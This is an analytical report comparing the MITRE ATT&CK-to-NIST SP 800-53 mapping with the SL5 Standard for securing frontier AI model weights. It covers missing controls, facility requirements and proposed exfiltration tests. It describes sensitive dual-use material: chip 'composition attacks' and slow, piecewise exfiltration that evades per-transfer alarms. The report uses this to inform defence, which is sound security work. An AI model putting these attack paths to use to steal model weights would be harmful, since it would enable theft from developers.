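The derivation selects eight of the 43 controls on SL5's list, and all eight are already in NIST's High baseline. None of the seven controls it adds to High are on SL5's list. A company that has already implemented High therefore gets no closer to that list by working through the mapping.

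The High baseline on its own contains 21 of SL5's controls, partly because it is much longer than the derived list. About 6% of High's entries are also in the SL5 Standard, compared with 15% of the derived list's, so the derived list is more selective. But a developer who wants to miss as few SL5 controls as possible would do better with High.

Most of the eight matches are also matches in name only. The MITRE mapping lists AC-4 Information Flow Enforcement for this attack largely because it can restrict outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues apply it to incoming data, requiring training data and other outside material to wait in a separate staging area until the company has screened it for hidden attacks. They extend SI-3, which most companies meet with anti-malware software, to cover poisoned training data and prompts written to make a model misbehave.

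IA-3 is on the derived list because it requires devices to identify themselves before they connect, which can keep an unknown laptop away from cloud storage. The SL5 Standard applies it to AI chips, which must prove their identity to each other before they exchange data. SA-4, SA-11 and SA-17 are on the list because of the Valid Accounts technique, probably because ATT&CK advises software developers not to leave passwords in their products. In the SL5 Standard, they cover contracts for AI chips, tests for counterfeit hardware and designs that allow for more than one supplier. Only SC-7, which controls the connections between a network and the outside, has broadly the same purpose in the derived list and the SL5 Standard.

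The comparison is somewhat unfair to the mapping because the path above is an ordinary network intrusion, while SL5 also covers spies, sabotage and tampered hardware. The first version of SL5 is also limited to measures that take years to prepare, and no one has shown that its controls would stop a state. Controls are missing from the derived list for different reasons, so each absence is worth investigating.

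### Why 35 controls are missing

**Scope rules** account for 25 of the 35 misses. Eighteen are enhancements in families that the mapping covers, but the Center for Threat-Informed Defense maps only whole controls. The other seven belong to the excluded families for buildings, staff and programme management. One of the 25 is SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration, the enhancement that fits this attack best.

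Giving each enhancement the pairs of its base control, as FedRAMP did for most of its scores, would add 11 more SL5 controls to the list, but it could also add hundreds of irrelevant ones. AC-4 alone has enhancements numbered up to 32, and the SL5 Standard uses only two of them. The mappers would have to judge each enhancement separately to identify those two.

Nine misses are whole controls in families that the mapping covers, so a different set of techniques might have found some of them. For example, SC-13, on the use of encryption, would join the list if the company added Data from Removable Media. A different set would help less with the supply chain controls, because only four controls from that family are paired with any technique in the version 14.1 data, and SR-6 is one of them. SL5's other supply chain requirements rest on five other NIST controls, so at least two of those must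 be missing from the mapping, and no choice of techniques could lead to them.

**Strength and settings.** Even if the mapping contained all 43 controls, the developer would have only a list of names. Thiergart and colleagues fill in the blanks NIST leaves in 19 of the controls, and for most they add guidance on applying them to AI. For example, SC-29 Heterogeneity requires an organisation to use diverse technologies for components of its choice. The SL5 Standard requires every network link between two buildings to pass through at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. CM-7(5) allows only approved software to run. The standard also prohibits writing and running code interactively next to the weights, a practice many researchers would find hard to give up.

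ATT&CK describes what attackers do on computers and networks. It has no obvious entry for a spy who follows an employee through a door, or one who reads a chip's electromagnetic emissions from the street. The SL5 Standard addresses the first attack with entrances that have two interlocking doors, and the second with shielding around both the building and the server racks that process protected models. The rack shielding must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

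Some of these requirements are also missing from SP 800-53. Thiergart and colleagues devote a separate chapter to how companies should build their facilities because NIST's catalog has no direct equivalent. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier, and windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. Where protected material is accessible outside locked containers, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes. A better mapping between ATT&CK and SP 800-53 could not produce these requirements, since neither catalog contains them.

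**Assets specific to AI.** A technique in ATT&CK is the same whatever the attacker steals. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, open cloud storage may expose credit card numbers or medical records, and the 33 controls paired with that technique would be the same for model weights. But the best defence depends on the size of the asset, which a list of attack techniques doesn't record. Under an SL5-style limit of 100 kilobytes per second, stealing a terabyte of weights would take 116 days, while a file of 100,000 card numbers, which might take up ten megabytes, would be out in under two minutes.

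AI chips raise a similar problem. Companies can require a chip to run only signed code, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that composition attacks can get around this. In these attacks, the attacker controls the computer that gives the chip its tasks. Each task is approved and harmless by itself, but in the right order they gradually move the model's weights to a place where the attacker can read them. Possible defences are firmware that accepts tasks only in an approved sequence, or larger blocks of code that the company has checked as a whole. Whether either would work for ordinary tasks such as training a model is still an open question.

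The five causes overlap. PE-19(1), on electromagnetic emissions, is missing because it is an enhancement, because its family is excluded and because ATT&CK has no matching attack. Removing only one of these causes would still leave it out.

### The case for working through the techniques anyway

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense makes a smaller claim for its mapping than the one tested here. Its *Published Projects* presents the mapping as a resource for assessing how well existing controls cover known threats, and as a foundation for bringing those threats into risk management. The exercise is useful for those purposes.

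The mapping exposes gaps. The High baseline leaves out covert channel analysis and output filtering, and one technique, System Information Discovery, has no mapped control. The company can't easily block that technique, but it can raise an alarm when the account of an engineer who never manages servers starts listing server hardware.

Writing down the path also helps the company prioritize its work, provided it looks at the steps instead of the totals. Attackers have many ways in, and blocking one leaves the others open. But anyone who steals the weights over a network has to read them from storage and send them out, so controls at these two points work even against attackers who came in by routes the company never considered. This favors starting with AC-3 and SC-7 and going straight to the enhancements AC-3(2), which requires two people to approve an action, and SC-7(10). Neither enhancement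 is in any NIST baseline.

The Center's product mappings can help with the details, because they include grades and reasons. For Data from Cloud Storage, they grade the protection from multi-factor authentication in Microsoft 365 as "significant" and that from role-based access control as "partial". They also grade Google's default encryption of stored files as "significant", but that overstates its value on this path. The storage service decrypts files for any account that has permission to read them, and this attacker has taken over such an account. The mappings also include a defence that a reader would not think of from the 33 NIST controls. Google can give customers a log of its own staff's access to their data, which may reveal a thief who works for the cloud provider or has hijacked an employee's account there.

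The strongest argument for the method is that every pairing of a technique with a control suggests a test. For example, SC-7(10) requires exfiltration tests but doesn't specify which attacks to try, so a company could use the techniques on the path. It could run these tests with a dummy file the size of its real model weights.

| Technique | Test | Result to record |
|---|---|---|
| Valid Accounts | Log in with an engineer's correct password from an unknown device | Whether the password alone is enough |
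| SSH | Connect to the storage server from an ordinary office laptop | Whether the server accepts the connection |
| Data from Cloud Storage | Copy the dummy file with one administrator's account | Whether a second person has to approve |
| Data Transfer Size Limits | Send the file out in small pieces | How much leaves before anyone reacts |
| Transfer Data to Cloud Account | Copy a backup to an outside account with the same provider | Whether anything blocks or records the copy |

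In the test with small pieces, suppose two companies both have SC-7 and SI-4 in place, and the testers send a one-terabyte file out of each at one gigabyte an hour, which takes about 42 days. The first company's alarm goes off only for single transfers above five gigabytes, so the company loses the whole file without noticing. The second company's alarm adds up all traffic to a destination and goes off at 20 gigabytes a day, which happens on the first day, after 2% of the file has left.

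The company can use the named effects from MITRE's cyber resiliency mapping to state what it expects each control to do, for example "SC-7 exposes the transfer before 5% of the file has left". Recording the results builds up evidence of how strongly each control works against a technique, which the mapped pairs of techniques and controls don't include.

### What AI developers say they use

At least one leading developer, Anthropic, names both catalogs in public. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the company's rules for handling increasingly capable models, contains a security standard for protecting model weights. The policy gives ATT&CK as an example of a framework for relating threats, valuable assets and ways of attack, and separately lists NIST 800-53 among the standards that Anthropic should align with where appropriate. It doesn't say which controls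 Anthropic selected, or whether the company used a mapping to help select them.

Security staff from AI companies also contributed to the SL5 Standard. Thiergart and colleagues thank Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's top security officer, and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. They add that being thanked doesn't imply endorsement of everything in the document, so the acknowledgments are weak evidence of what these companies do. They built the standard on SP 800-53 because high-security organisations already use the catalog widely, those that have implemented its controls can adopt an overlay easily, and an overlay makes clear what is new. None of these reasons depends on knowing which techniques a control mitigates.

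*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which cites the MITRE mapping, similarly recommends that developers begin with a framework organised by function, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and build up databases of attackers' techniques for later use.
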